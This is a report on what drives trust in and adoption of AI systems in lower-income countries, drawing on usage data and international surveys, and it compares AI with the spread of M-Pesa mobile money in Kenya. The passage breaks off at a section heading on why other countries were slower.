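# What drives trust in and adoption of AI systems in lower-income countries

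## Which AI systems are used in lower-income countries, and who chooses them?

Most of the AI systems people use in lower-income countries come from companies in the United States and China. Some are finished products, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, while others are models that local programmers rent or download and build into their own services. A farmer, a bank, a start-up and a health ministry may all rely on the same foreign model for quite different reasons. Their choice of system might depend on evidence that it is safe, its vendor's home country, its cost, and how well it has been adapted to local conditions.

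The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person and resets the thresholds every July. Lower-income countries are those in the bottom two groups. The low-income group includes Uganda, Malawi and Mozambique. The lower-middle-income group includes Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh and India, and its upper limit was $4,495 per person in the year to June 2026. South Africa, Thailand and Brazil are in the upper-middle-income group. Statistics for the "Global South" usually combine all three groups, which makes poor countries look better supplied with AI than they are.

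### Adoption, embedding and trust

Adoption happens when a person, firm or public body begins to use an AI system. The system may later become embedded, meaning it is so much a part of routine work or a public service that it would be hard to remove. A student who uses a chatbot to study for an exam has adopted it. A ministry has embedded a supplier's software if its clinics cannot register births without it.

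Trust is the willingness to rely on a system, or on its maker, when one could be harmed by doing so. The idea goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a 1995 article by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman that is still a standard reference in management research. The article traces trust to beliefs about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at a particular task, so a chatbot that writes good English may be useless at identifying cassava disease. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who relies on the other party, beyond that party's own profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that person accepts, which for a software vendor mostly means keeping its word about data, prices and continued service. Software can have ability, but only the company behind it, or the government behind the company, can have benevolence and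 integrity.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also distinguished trust from risk-taking, which happens when a person's trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Someone can therefore strongly distrust a vendor and still use its product for something trivial.

The four factors relate to these beliefs in different ways. Demonstrated safety is evidence the chooser can see, such as a trial, certification or audit, that a system works and does not cause undue harm. It mainly affects beliefs about ability. Vendor origin is the country where the supplier is based and whose laws and politics bind it. An official who fears that Washington or Beijing could read ministry data or cut off the service doubts the vendor's benevolence or integrity, even if she thinks the software is excellent. Local adaptation means changing a system to fit local languages, devices, data, rules and working practices, which improves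 its ability where people will use it. A low price is no reason to think a system is reliable, but it may persuade people to try one they do not much trust.

### Four kinds of chooser

Individuals mostly choose a chatbot on a phone, usually the free version, which limits use, and they can easily stop using it. Firms buy subscriptions or business software with AI built in, and their staff must then change how they work. Developers choose a model to build on. They can pay the model's owner for each request their program sends, or use an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Governments choose through procurement, often with a donor who pays part of the bill and attaches conditions, and their contracts can remain in force after the officials who signed them have left.

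Several parties' choices can determine which AI system a person uses. In a hypothetical text-message advice line for pregnant women, a foundation pays for the service, a health ministry approves it, a local software company picks the underlying model, and a woman with a question decides whether to send it. The company may have compared prices per message, and the ministry may have asked whether anyone had run a trial. The woman probably does not know which model answers her, but she bears the harm if the answer is wrong.

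### How many people use AI, and which systems

Usage statistics cover individuals far better than other kinds of users. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank working paper, tracked visits to the 60 most popular websites for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The data came from Semrush, which estimates web traffic from panels of internet users, tracking codes and server logs. ChatGPT took 77% of the traffic worldwide in April 2025, and chatbots together took 95%. Six of the seven most visited tools were American.

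ChatGPT also led in lower-middle-income countries. They sent it about 816 million visits that month, roughly seventeen times as many as they sent to DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot that ranked second in the world. Other non-American tools were used mostly in their home regions. The Chinese chatbot Doubao drew over 90% of its users from China, and the French Le Chat drew 69% of its traffic from Europe. In 2025, ChatGPT was the main chatbot in countries without a popular one of their own.

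Very few people in the poorest countries used it, however. The table gives the figures of Liu and colleagues by income group.

| Income group | Internet users who used ChatGPT, April 2025 | Growth in that share over one year | Monthly visits per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24.3% | 41% | 8.0 |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% | 38% | 7.8 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% | 19% | 8.2 |
| Low | 0.7% | 161% | 12.4 |

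The last column shows that people in poor countries who use ChatGPT return to it at least as often as people in rich ones, but fewer people there start using it. Visits from low-income countries grew fastest, but only from 2.3 million a month to nearly 10 million, compared with 2.5 billion from high-income countries. In lower-middle-income countries, the number of users grew by 37%, but the share of internet users who use ChatGPT rose by only 19% because the number of internet users also grew.

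These percentages count only internet users. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable internet access. Multiplying the two figures implies that about 0.2% of people in those countries, or one in 550, used ChatGPT in spring 2025.

The true share was probably higher. Semrush captures only part of the traffic inside mobile apps, and it misses AI built into other services, such as search engines or phone assistants. That gap matters most where people's only computer is a phone. The data also omit developers who send requests directly to a model and firms that run open-weight models on their own machines, so, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, most use by firms and developers is not counted. Their figures are also well over a year old, and the levels have surely risen since.

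Microsoft publishes a newer series that estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The latest edition, released on 21 September 2026, covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). For April to June 2026, the estimates were 18.8% for the world, 28.8% for the Global North and 16.2% for the Global South, according to a 28 September 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives year-earlier figures of 22.9% for the North and 13.1% for the South. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but both shares rose by about a quarter.

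Neither bloc matches the lower-income group. IT-Online reported that South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and ranked 46th. Countries like it raise the southern average.

The estimates also depend on many assumptions, most of all for the poorest countries. Misra and colleagues start with Windows computers whose owners let Microsoft collect diagnostic data, and calculate the share of those users who visit AI sites. They multiply this share by a measure of how common computers are in the country. To avoid implausibly low results, they rescale that measure so that even the country with the fewest computers per head gets a value of 0.1. Then they add phone users, assuming that the balance between phone and computer is the same for AI as for all web browsing, and subtract an estimate of people who use both.

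The last step can greatly affect the estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first two steps show 4% of working-age people using AI on a computer, and that the country has twice as much web traffic from phones as from computers. The method then puts phone users at 8%, adds the two groups, subtracts an overlap of 0.32% (4% of 8%), and arrives at 11.7%. The multiplier accounts for about two thirds of that figure, without any observation of AI use on phones.

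Computer owners in a poor country are likely to be richer and better educated than people who have only a phone, so estimating everyone's use from theirs probably overstates it. In the 2025 method, the researchers pooled Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda into a single East African figure because these countries had too little traffic for separate estimates.

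*Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) cites two very different estimates of AI use in Kenya. In one report, 97.5% of the country's online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month, while another put Kenyan usage at 8.7%. Part of the gap arises because the higher figure excludes people who are offline. But if the lower figure covers all adults, that exclusion cannot explain the whole gap, because only about one Kenyan adult in eleven would then be online, and far more are. Online surveys also tend to reach people who already spend a lot of time online, which may account for some of the rest.

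The level of AI use in any one lower-income country is quite uncertain, but the ranking of countries by use is much more certain. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's AI use and its income per person. Liu and colleagues, using entirely different data, found that income per person also predicts how fast use grows.

### Who never gets to choose

Many people cannot choose an AI system because they lack the means to use one. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics, which are electricity, internet access and digital skills. According to the company's report for the first quarter of 2026, 88.9% of people in the Global South have electricity (98.1% in the Global North), 65.7% use the internet (90.1%), 48.2% have basic digital skills (70.1%), and 15.4% used generative AI (27.5%).

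Among people with basic digital skills, about 32% used AI in the South and about 39% in the North. If people with these skills in the South had used AI at the northern rate, the share of people using AI in the South would have been 18.9% rather than 15.4%, closing less than a third of the gap with the North. If the South had instead had the North's level of skills and kept its own rate of use, the share would have been 22.4%, closing well over half of the gap. These estimates are rough, because the access data are older than the usage data and the two blocs are so broad. They suggest that most of the gap comes from a lack of access and skills, rather than a lack of interest, and arises before people choose between chatbots.

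In lower-income countries, mobile phones are more common than internet connections. The World Bank's Global Findex survey, published in 2025, found that about 84% of adults in low- and middle-income countries owned a mobile phone. That figure includes upper-middle-income countries, so ownership in the poorest countries is lower. Basic phones can handle calls, text messages and mobile money but cannot run a chatbot app, so their owners can only use AI through a text or voice service that someone else has chosen to build.

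Firms and ministries face further limits. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak data, skills, management and institutions alongside electricity and connectivity as constraints on adoption. A small business with a good connection may still have no digital records for an AI system to use. Access also depends partly on cost, since some people are offline because they cannot afford a device or a data bundle.

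### A rule for the decision

For those who can choose, a simple rule helps to keep the four factors apart. Suppose a person believes that a system will work with probability p. If it works, it brings a benefit B. If it fails, it causes a loss L. Using it costs c either way. The person should use it if

pB − (1 − p)L − c > 0

Solving for p gives the least confidence that justifies going ahead:

p > (L + c) / (B + L)

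The rule is an illustration, and the numbers that follow are invented. Few people calculate this way, but the rule shows when a low price matters.

A farmer might ask a chatbot which pesticide to spray on the season's only crop. If correct advice would gain her 10, wrong advice would lose her 20, and the service costs 0.5, she needs the probability of correct advice to be above 20.5/30, or 0.68. If the service becomes free, the threshold falls only to 20/30, or 0.67, so removing the price barely changes her decision.

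For a student who wants help wording a letter, B is 1, L is 0.5 and c is again 0.5. He needs a p above 0.67 to use a chatbot at that price, but only above 0.33 if it is free. A free chatbot can therefore be worth trying even if he expects it to fail more often than it succeeds. In both cases, making the service free lowers the required confidence by c/(B + L), so price matters less when there is more to gain or lose.

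The other three factors affect different terms. A good trial result or a certificate can raise p, and a bad trial result can lower it. Local adaptation can raise both p and B, because advice in a language the farmer reads well is more likely to be right for her and more useful when it is right. Vendor origin mostly affects L. It matters to a ministry that must consider whether a foreign government could cut off the service, but it may not matter at all to many individuals.

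Some of what the rule leaves out matters most for poor people. It treats a loss of 20 as exactly twice as bad as missing a gain of 10, but a failed harvest may hurt a household with no savings far more than that. If the farmer's loss counts double, she needs a p of 0.81. The rule also assumes that she loses nothing by doing without the system. If pests will destroy a quarter of the crop anyway and no adviser will come, doing nothing is worth, say, −5, and the p she needs drops to about 0.52. Poverty can make people more or less cautious about AI, depending on what they would otherwise do.

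The formula also leaves open whose p and L it uses. The p is a belief and can be wrong. A farmer who is 90% sure of a chatbot that is right half the time will follow its advice and lose 5.5 on average each time, so high trust is good only when the system deserves it. The L is the loss to whoever chooses the system. An official who approves the pregnancy advice line may face only an awkward newspaper story if it fails, and can rationally accept a system that the woman sending the question would refuse if she knew what the official knew.

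### What older technologies can tell

ChatGPT has been available to the public only since November 2022, which is long enough to study how people adopt a technology but short for studying how it becomes embedded. Mobile money, which lets people hold and send cash balances by phone, is much further along in lower-income countries, as are the mobile networks that foreign companies built there and the digital systems that donors paid for in clinics and ministries. Researchers can see which of these technologies people trusted, which ones governments found they could not replace, and which fell out of use when the grant ended.

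Xavier Cirera, Diego Comin, Marcio Cruz and Kyungmin Lee also look to earlier technologies for lessons about AI in *AI Adoption in Developing Countries: Lessons from the Adoption of other Advanced Digital Technologies*, which the World Bank lists among the background papers for its World Development Report 2026. Earlier work by members of the group suggests why the comparison is useful. When Cirera, Comin and Cruz surveyed firms, they found that the most advanced method a firm had for a task was often not the one it used most. A company could own accounting software and still do its books by hand. Comin and Martí Mestieri, using two centuries of data, found that new technologies had reached poor countries with ever shorter delays, while the gap between rich and poor countries in how widely they used them had grown. AI fits this pattern fairly well. DeepSeek reached Nairobi and New York at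 about the same time, but a far larger share of people use chatbots in rich countries than in poor ones.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The sender of a mobile money transfer finds out within minutes whether it arrived, but a chatbot's wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so its users may go on believing in a high p long after a mobile money customer would have lost patience. Operators and their suppliers update mobile network software remotely, but calls normally work much the same afterwards. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, the answers can change, and a ministry's tests of the old model may be a poor guide to the new one. Mobile money needed thousands of shopkeepers to exchange cash, and networks needed towers and foreign loans, whereas a chatbot uses networks that already exist. A developer can also copy an open-weight model for the price of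 the download, which gives the vendor's home country less control than it had over telecom equipment.

Each older case is also a better comparison for some of those choosing AI than for others. Cirera and colleagues surveyed firms, and a firm that never used its accounting software is a good guide to one that buys an AI subscription and lets it lapse. The surveys are less useful for understanding a teenager with a free chatbot, who doesn't need a manager's approval, a training budget or organized records.

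## Do people in lower-income countries trust AI, and does trust lead to use?

In the largest international survey of trust in AI, respondents in Nigeria, India and Egypt reported the most trust. Nearly all of these respondents are online and most have a degree. Researchers know much less about everyone else in lower-income countries, and the trust they have measured explains rather little about who uses AI.

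### What the surveys found and whom they missed

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 adults online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne study with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. Respondents rated how willing they were to rely on an AI system's output, share personal information with it and trust it, from 1 (completely unwilling) to 7 (completely willing). The researchers counted anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" as trusting. By that measure, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, against 39% in advanced ones.

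The researchers used the International Monetary Fund's grouping of "emerging" economies, which includes Saudi Arabia, Poland and Chile as well as India, so not all of them are poor. Only three of the 47 countries are lower-income, and none is in the low-income group. Those three had the highest shares of people willing to trust AI, at 79% in Nigeria, 76% in India and 71% in Egypt. The table compares them with three European countries, using figures from Gillespie and colleagues.

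| Country | Average trust (1–7) | Average concern about risks (1–5) | Use AI at least every few months | Respondents with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 3.2 | 92% | 78% |
| India | 5.2 | 3.4 | 92% | 87% |
| Egypt | 4.9 | 3.2 | 90% | 82% |
| Romania | 4.1 | 3.4 | 62% | 56% |
| Denmark | 3.8 | 3.5 | 57% | 45% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 3.4 | 55% | 35% |

The average scores indicate weaker trust than the percentages do. Nigeria's average was slightly above 5, the score for "somewhat willing" to trust AI.

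The main weakness of the data, shown in the last column, is that graduates dominate the samples in all three lower-income countries, where only a small minority of adults have a degree. The Egyptian and Nigerian samples were also more urban than the national populations. The differences between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues accounted for age and education. But only 1% of their Indian respondents, about ten people, had left school at lower secondary level or earlier. Statistical adjustment cannot make so few people represent several hundred million, and it cannot account for people who are offline.

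Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found less positive attitudes. Pew surveyed adults in 25 countries in spring 2025 and asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. The median shares across countries were 34% more concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited. In Nigeria, 20% were more excited, according to a summary of the survey on Gondola. That was among the highest shares, behind 29% in Israel and 22% in South Korea and Sweden. Nigeria therefore ranks near the top of both surveys, with 20% in Pew's and 79% in the other.

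Much of that gap comes from how the questions were worded. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern, while Gillespie and colleagues asked about each feeling separately. In the emerging economies they surveyed, 82% felt optimistic about AI and 56% felt worried, so many people felt both. The samples differ too. Pew interviews people face to face in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria, so it reaches some people without an internet connection.

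Many of those people have little opinion of AI. According to Pew data reported by Futurism, 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard "a lot" about AI, compared with about half in Japan, Germany and France. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) add in *Concern and excitement about AI* that less educated people and light internet users are especially likely to be more concerned than excited. The rest of the population probably does not share the online panels' enthusiasm.

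*Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey with a younger sample, which the charity Restless Development ran in March 2026 with researchers from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. They collected 1,864 responses from more than 65 countries. The largest numbers came from ten African and South Asian countries and the United Kingdom. About two thirds of respondents used AI every day. Nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to an article by the researchers that Stuff, a South African technology site, republished.

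These respondents were mostly urban, and most had finished secondary school or university. Even if every response had come from the eleven main countries, the average would be under 170 per country. Meta AI was the most popular tool, followed by Claude, whereas ChatGPT was far ahead in 2025 web traffic. The respondents' ranking may be partly right, because web-traffic data miss the use of Meta AI inside WhatsApp, but it may also mean that the sample is unusual.

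A Cisco survey with the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation, agrees with the Melbourne one. TechAfrica News (2025) reported that people in India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa used and trusted AI the most, ahead of Europeans. Of the four, only India is a lower-income country. If both surveys reached the same kind of well-connected respondent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

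### What goes with trust

Gillespie and colleagues also tried to find out which beliefs go with trust. They used structural equation modelling, a technique that combines answers to related questions into scores and then estimates how well each score predicts another while holding the rest constant. Four scores predicted trust in AI:

- confidence in institutions (0.62), meaning the belief that current laws make AI use safe and that governments, companies, universities and hospitals will use AI in the public interest;
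- expected benefits (0.23);
- knowledge of AI, including training and confidence in using it (0.11);
- concern about risks (−0.08).

The first coefficient implies that if two people match on benefits, knowledge and risk, but one has confidence in institutions that is one standard deviation higher, that person will score 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust. Trust in turn predicted acceptance of AI, with a coefficient of 0.43, so confidence in institutions has an indirect link to acceptance of 0.62 × 0.43, or 0.27. Adding its direct link of 0.17 gives a total of 0.44. The same calculation for knowledge gives a total of 0.17.

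This fits the idea that trust involves the benevolence and integrity of the people behind a system as well as the system's ability. But the model is not evidence that passing an AI law would raise trust. Gillespie and colleagues collected all the answers from the same people at one time, and they warn against reading cause into them. Enjoying a chatbot may lead someone to think that the companies and regulators are doing a decent job.

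The two main scores also overlap. The trust score includes whether people think AI systems are safe and secure to use, and the institutional score includes whether they think laws make AI use safe. People who agree with one statement will mostly agree with the other, which helps explain why the model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, an unusually high figure for opinion data. 83% of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so their confidence in legal safeguards must mostly be a general feeling that someone is in charge.

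Trust in AI also differs from trust in the state. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark and Romania, both members of the European Union. In spring 2026, 67% of Danes and 25% of Romanians tended to trust their national parliament. Yet Romanians had rated the safeguards around AI as more adequate than Danes did, at 4.2 against 3.7 out of 7.

The model pools all 47 countries, so its coefficients mostly describe people in richer ones, and the pattern could differ in poorer ones. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) repeated its analysis separately for each country, using data from 11,259 people who already used AI. Positive attitudes to AI predicted trust in every country, but people's confidence in their own ability to use AI predicted it only in some. None of the twelve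 was a lower-income country.

### Does trust lead to use?

Individuals who trust AI use it more. In the Melbourne data, the correlation between trust and frequency of use is 0.48, so trust statistically accounts for about 23% of the variation in use. Among employees, the correlation is 0.46. But when Gillespie and colleagues modeled how often employees use AI at work, controlling for other factors, trust had a coefficient of only 0.05, compared with 0.46 for AI literacy and 0.23 for an employer's support for AI. People who understand AI tend both to trust it and to use it, which seems to explain most of the raw correlation.

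The 0.05 estimate of trust's effect on use may be too low, because people become literate in AI partly by using it, so holding literacy constant removes some of any effect trust had. The model also covers only employees whose organisations already use AI. But other survey answers also suggest that trust has little effect on use. When Gillespie and colleagues asked employees who never used AI at work why they didn't, 58% said it wasn't helpful or necessary for their job and 12% said they did not trust it. Distrust ranked among the top three reasons mainly in rich countries such as the United States, Australia and Sweden.

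People can use a free chatbot for small tasks without trusting it much, and they also use AI without knowing it, and so without having decided to trust it. *Investigating Artificial Intelligence Digital Sovereignty in Mobile Shopping Apps* (Grispos and Qureshi, 2026) examined the files that three leading Nigerian shopping apps, Jumia, Konga and Jiji, leave on a phone. It found signs of AI-driven product recommendations and customer-service bots, and little disclosure of either. The study inferred this from file names and stored data, and did not observe the AI running.

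Romanians trust AI slightly more than Danes do but use it much less. Trust was 4.1 for Romanians and 3.8 for Danes on the Melbourne scale. According to the EU's statistical office, 17.8% of Romanians aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months in 2025, the lowest share in the EU, against 48.4% of Danes, the highest. Lucau and colleagues think that differences in digital skills and in opportunities to use AI at work or in education fit the gap in use better than trust does, though their data cannot separate the causes.

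The figures for use and trust come from different samples, so comparing them needs some care. The trust scores come from online panels in which regular AI use was 62% in Romania and 57% in Denmark, the reverse of the official ranking. The Romanian panel had more graduates, and Romanians who have never used AI may well trust it less than those who answered. Neither is a lower-income country, so the comparison shows only that a large gap in use can exist without a matching gap in measured trust.

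It also doesn't show that trust makes no difference to individuals. Lucau and colleagues warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring how individuals behave from country averages. In an invented example, half the people in each of two countries trust AI. In the first, 70% of those who trust it use it, as do 30% of those who don't. In the second, the shares are 25% and 5%. Trust predicts use within both countries, but it can't explain why 50% of people use AI in the first and 15% in the second, because the level of trust is the same in both.

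Trust can make people in poorer countries more confident that an AI system will work, but it probably won't lead to use if they can't afford a smartphone or data. In every African country in the survey of young people except Nigeria, more than half of respondents said that high data costs limited their use of AI, even though they were fairly well-placed. Low use in the poorest countries therefore doesn't show that people distrust AI.

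Rawat, He and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Billion AI Index*, interviewed eleven founders, developers and product leaders who build AI services for these markets. The interviewees thought trust affected uptake, along with cost, usability and reliability. But they were commenting on an index the researchers had already drawn up, so the interviews can't show how much trust matters.

### Does use build trust?

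Use leading to trust could also explain the correlation, if people try a chatbot, find it helpful and come to rely on it. But wider use hasn't always come with more trust. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed separate samples in 17 countries in late 2022 and two years later, repeating some of the questions. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43% and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. The researchers suggest that people had seen AI's errors and adjusted their expectations.

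The figures for individual countries don't fit that explanation very well. If people lost trust mainly by encountering mistakes, trust should have fallen most where use grew most. In Japan, use at work barely moved, from 49% to 51%, but willingness to rely on AI halved, from 43% to 21%. In the United States, use at work rose from 37% to 66%, while average willingness to rely slipped only from 4.2 to 3.9 out of 7. In India, the only lower-income country in the comparison, use at work rose from 89% to 96% and willingness to rely went from 5.4 to 5.2. News coverage may have contributed more to the fall in trust. Belief that the law was adequate, one part of the institutional score, did not change overall in these two years, so it cannot account for the fall.

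Use may affect different parts of trust in opposite ways. Restless Development found that daily users were the most concerned about AI. Their biggest worries, according to the researchers' article, were the ownership of data and the power of AI companies. People can have these doubts about the makers' benevolence and integrity while growing more confident that the software is competent. The doubts did not stop these respondents from using AI every day. Alternatively, young people who follow AI closely may both use it more and read more about its dangers. Only studies that follow the same people over time, or give some of them access at random, could settle whether use or concern comes first.

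### Do people check what AI tells them?

The best-known warning about excessive trust in AI in a lower-income country comes from a paper that Shivani Kapania and colleagues published in spring 2022, before ChatGPT. They interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed another 459, and 79% of those surveyed said they would accept decisions made by AI. The researchers described an "AI authority" that was not based on evidence of what the systems could do. People forgave errors, blamed themselves when something went wrong, and felt grateful for the service. Most respondents had never typed a question into the AI systems they had in mind, so the study records attitudes before chatbots and is a poor guide to how Indians treat chatbots now.

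Newer evidence covers what people do with AI output, though mostly in richer countries. In the Melbourne survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, 42% at least sometimes and 24% only rarely. AI had led 56% to make mistakes in their work, by their own account. A larger share of students, 76%, said they had relied on output without evaluating it.

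Trust matters more for whether people check AI output than for whether they use AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who trusted AI more evaluated its output less often (coefficient −0.24), while those with more AI literacy evaluated it more often (0.41). Employees who had received some training were more likely to check AI output regularly (53% against 40%), but also more likely to have used AI carelessly or against the rules (63% against 46%), even after the researchers allowed for how often employees used it.

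In *Learners in the Age of AI*, a report for the research group EdTech Hub, Weatherall (2026) judged that current data probably underestimate how much children and young people in low- and middle-income countries use generative AI outside school, where no teacher can correct a wrong answer.

It is unclear whether users who trust AI get more out of it. Bokun and Chakraborty (2026), in *Trusting AI to increase productivity?*, screened 4,977 papers and found none that connected trust in generative AI with productivity in the Global South. They excluded journal articles early on, so they may have missed relevant studies. Their own survey had 36 respondents, only three of whom were born in the Global South and still worked there. Those three trusted AI more than the others did but didn't report larger gains in productivity.

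### Why reported trust is high

The surveys probably overstate trust in lower-income countries. Their respondents were more educated and connected than the general population, so the true national levels are surely lower. It is less clear that this explains the gap with rich countries, which remained after the researchers adjusted for education. A less serious problem is that people in some countries tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says, which would inflate every score. But this habit should also have raised Nigerians' reported concern about risks, which averaged 3.2, below Finland's 3.4.

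Optimism about AI's benefits is a better candidate for explaining trust, but it seems to lead to trust mainly where people also believe that someone responsible is in charge. More people believe this in India, Nigeria and Egypt, and in China and the rich Gulf states. In the Melbourne survey, 95 per cent of Nigerians expected a wide range of benefits. Colombians, Chileans and Argentines expected benefits as much as Egyptians did, scoring 3.9 out of 5, but their trust scores were only 4.0 or 4.1, compared with Egypt's 4.9. They were also more worried about risks and much less convinced that the law kept AI safe.

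People in these countries may trust AI because they have not yet seen it fail. Pew's results count against this, since people with the least exposure to the internet are more concerned about AI. The Indian and Nigerian panels that trust AI most are also among its heaviest users. But people can use AI heavily without noticing its mistakes. Shona and Luganda speakers in the young people's survey complained of errors in their own languages, but they may miss errors in a medical or legal answer written in fluent English.

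A lack of good alternatives could also raise trust in AI. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI fills gaps in places with few doctors. They also found that 66% of people in emerging economies had seen AI make things fairer, against 43% in advanced economies, one of the largest differences between the two groups. Someone used to biased officials might reasonably prefer software. But if a lack of alternatives were the main reason, trust should be highest among people with the least money. In the Melbourne data as a whole, people who placed themselves in the high-income group were about twice as likely to trust AI as those in the low-income group. The explanation best fits people such as villagers with no clinic nearby, and hardly any of them took part in the online surveys that found high trust.

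## What made people trust mobile money?

Surveys of AI users cannot show whether people use a system because they trust it or trust it because they have used it. Research on mobile money can better separate these explanations because economists have followed the same Kenyan households from year to year and, in other countries, randomly chosen which villages or workers got the service.

Phone companies run most mobile money services, and customers do not need a bank account. The world had 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025, and $2.1 trillion passed through them, according to *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), published by GSMA, the phone operators' trade association. Just over half of the accounts are in sub-Saharan Africa. Customers use only about a quarter of all accounts in a given month. Some people hold several accounts, but many others have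 adopted mobile money without making it a regular part of their lives.

### From cash to phone and back

The service depends on mobile money agents, most of whom are shopkeepers or sellers of phone credit. A new customer registers with an agent in a few minutes by showing an identity document. To deposit money, she gives the agent cash, the agent sends the same amount of electronic money to her account, and a message on her phone confirms it. She can then send money to any phone number in the country from a menu that works on even the most basic phone. The recipient can go to any agent and exchange the electronic money for cash, minus a fee.

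A mobile money agent takes deposits by exchanging his own electronic money for the customer's cash. In Kenya, a new agent had to buy about $1,000 of electronic money before he could serve anyone, according to *Mobile Money*, a research review (Suri, 2017). If a customer deposits $50 on his first day, he keeps her cash and transfers $50 of his electronic money to her, leaving him with $950. She loses nothing if he leaves town that night. She has to trust him only between handing over the cash and reading the message that confirms the transfer, though she still needs some agent to have cash when she wants to withdraw her money.

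Safaricom, the phone company that runs Kenya's M-Pesa service, deposits the money it collects in commercial bank trust accounts that belong to the customers collectively. It began with one account at one bank and later added two more banks to spread the risk, according to *Mobile Money* (Jack and Suri, 2011). Jack and Suri found that the early protection was weaker than the word "trust" suggests, because Safaricom could draw on these accounts as freely as on an ordinary current account and the banks did not have to keep special reserves against them.

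Regulators have since tried stronger safeguards. Pathways Commission's *Regulating mobile money* (2019) lists trusts that hold customers' money in Kenya and Tanzania, a faster bankruptcy procedure in Kenya, and deposit insurance in Nigeria that covers each customer's share of the pooled account. But M-Pesa had become nearly universal in Kenya without such insurance, while Nigeria was for years one of the industry's disappointments. Few customers probably compared these arrangements before signing up.

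### How M-Pesa spread in Kenya

Safaricom launched M-Pesa in March 2007, after a pilot that began in 2005 with clients of a microfinance lender and was supported by a British aid grant. After feedback from the pilot, the company changed the product and sold it as a way to send money to family and friends. There was already plenty of demand for this because many city workers support relatives elsewhere. The average transfer in 2008 covered 200 kilometres. Taking the money by bus would have cost about $5, while M-Pesa charged about 35 cents.

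Kenyans had also been sending money by phone on their own. They bought phone credit and sent it to a relative, who sold it to a local broker for cash. Almost all of them paid for calls in advance, so Safaricom's customers had long been used to giving the company small sums and getting what they had paid for. The company had nearly 80% of the mobile market, and Jack and Suri attribute part of M-Pesa's success to Safaricom's standing as one of the country's most respected companies.

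Agents were another reason people trusted mobile money. In early 2008 Kenya had fewer than 1,000 bank branches and about 3,000 M-Pesa agents. The average household lived 4.9 kilometres from an agent in 2007 and 1.4 kilometres from one in 2015, when the nearest bank branch was still 6 kilometres away. Agents also had to manage their stock well, because they could not pay customers if they ran out of notes. Suri cites evidence that agents restocked cash or electronic money almost daily.

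Jack and Suri interviewed 3,000 households in September 2008 and reached 2,016 of them again the following year. The number of agents grew fourfold between the two rounds. The table gives some of their results.

| | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Households that used M-Pesa | 43% | 69% |
| Users who trusted their agent | 65% | 95% |
| Users who had been unable to withdraw money from the agent | 16% | 5% |
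| Users who rated M-Pesa 10 out of 10 | 55% | 35% |
| Users who said its closure would hurt them badly | 85% | 91% |
| Non-users who said they had no phone | 28% | 60% |
| Non-users who said they did not trust it | 0% | 3% |

Trust probably rose less than the survey results suggest. The 2008 question was about the nearest agent, while the 2009 question was about the agents in the customer's last two transactions, whom the customer had presumably chosen. The measured fall in failed withdrawals has the same problem. Still, the newer users were poorer and less educated than the early ones, so one might have expected them to be warier.

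By 2009, people were coming to rely on M-Pesa. More users said they could not do without it, even as the share who gave it the highest rating fell. Almost nobody stayed away because they distrusted it, and most non-users had no phone.

Kenyans also came to trust mobile money gradually. Mbiti and Weil (2011), in *Mobile Banking*, found little evidence that people stored wealth in M-Pesa in its first years. Jack and Suri found that about 80% of user households saved with it, but they counted any money left there for more than a day as savings. The first customers mostly used M-Pesa to send money to other people, which limited what they could lose. By 2024, half of all adults in Kenya had saved through mobile money in the past year, and 32% had borrowed from a mobile money provider, according to Storchi.

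The Central Bank of Kenya let M-Pesa start before it had written full rules. As the service grew, commercial banks lobbied the central bank to restrict it. The central bank audited M-Pesa, found few problems and left it open, and a payments law followed only in 2011. People who ran M-Pesa and Safaricom later listed this order of events among the reasons for their success, though their account may be self-interested. The audit mattered because a hostile regulator could have closed the service, but it can't explain why households joined, since they were already joining fast when the banks started to complain.

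### Why other countries were slower

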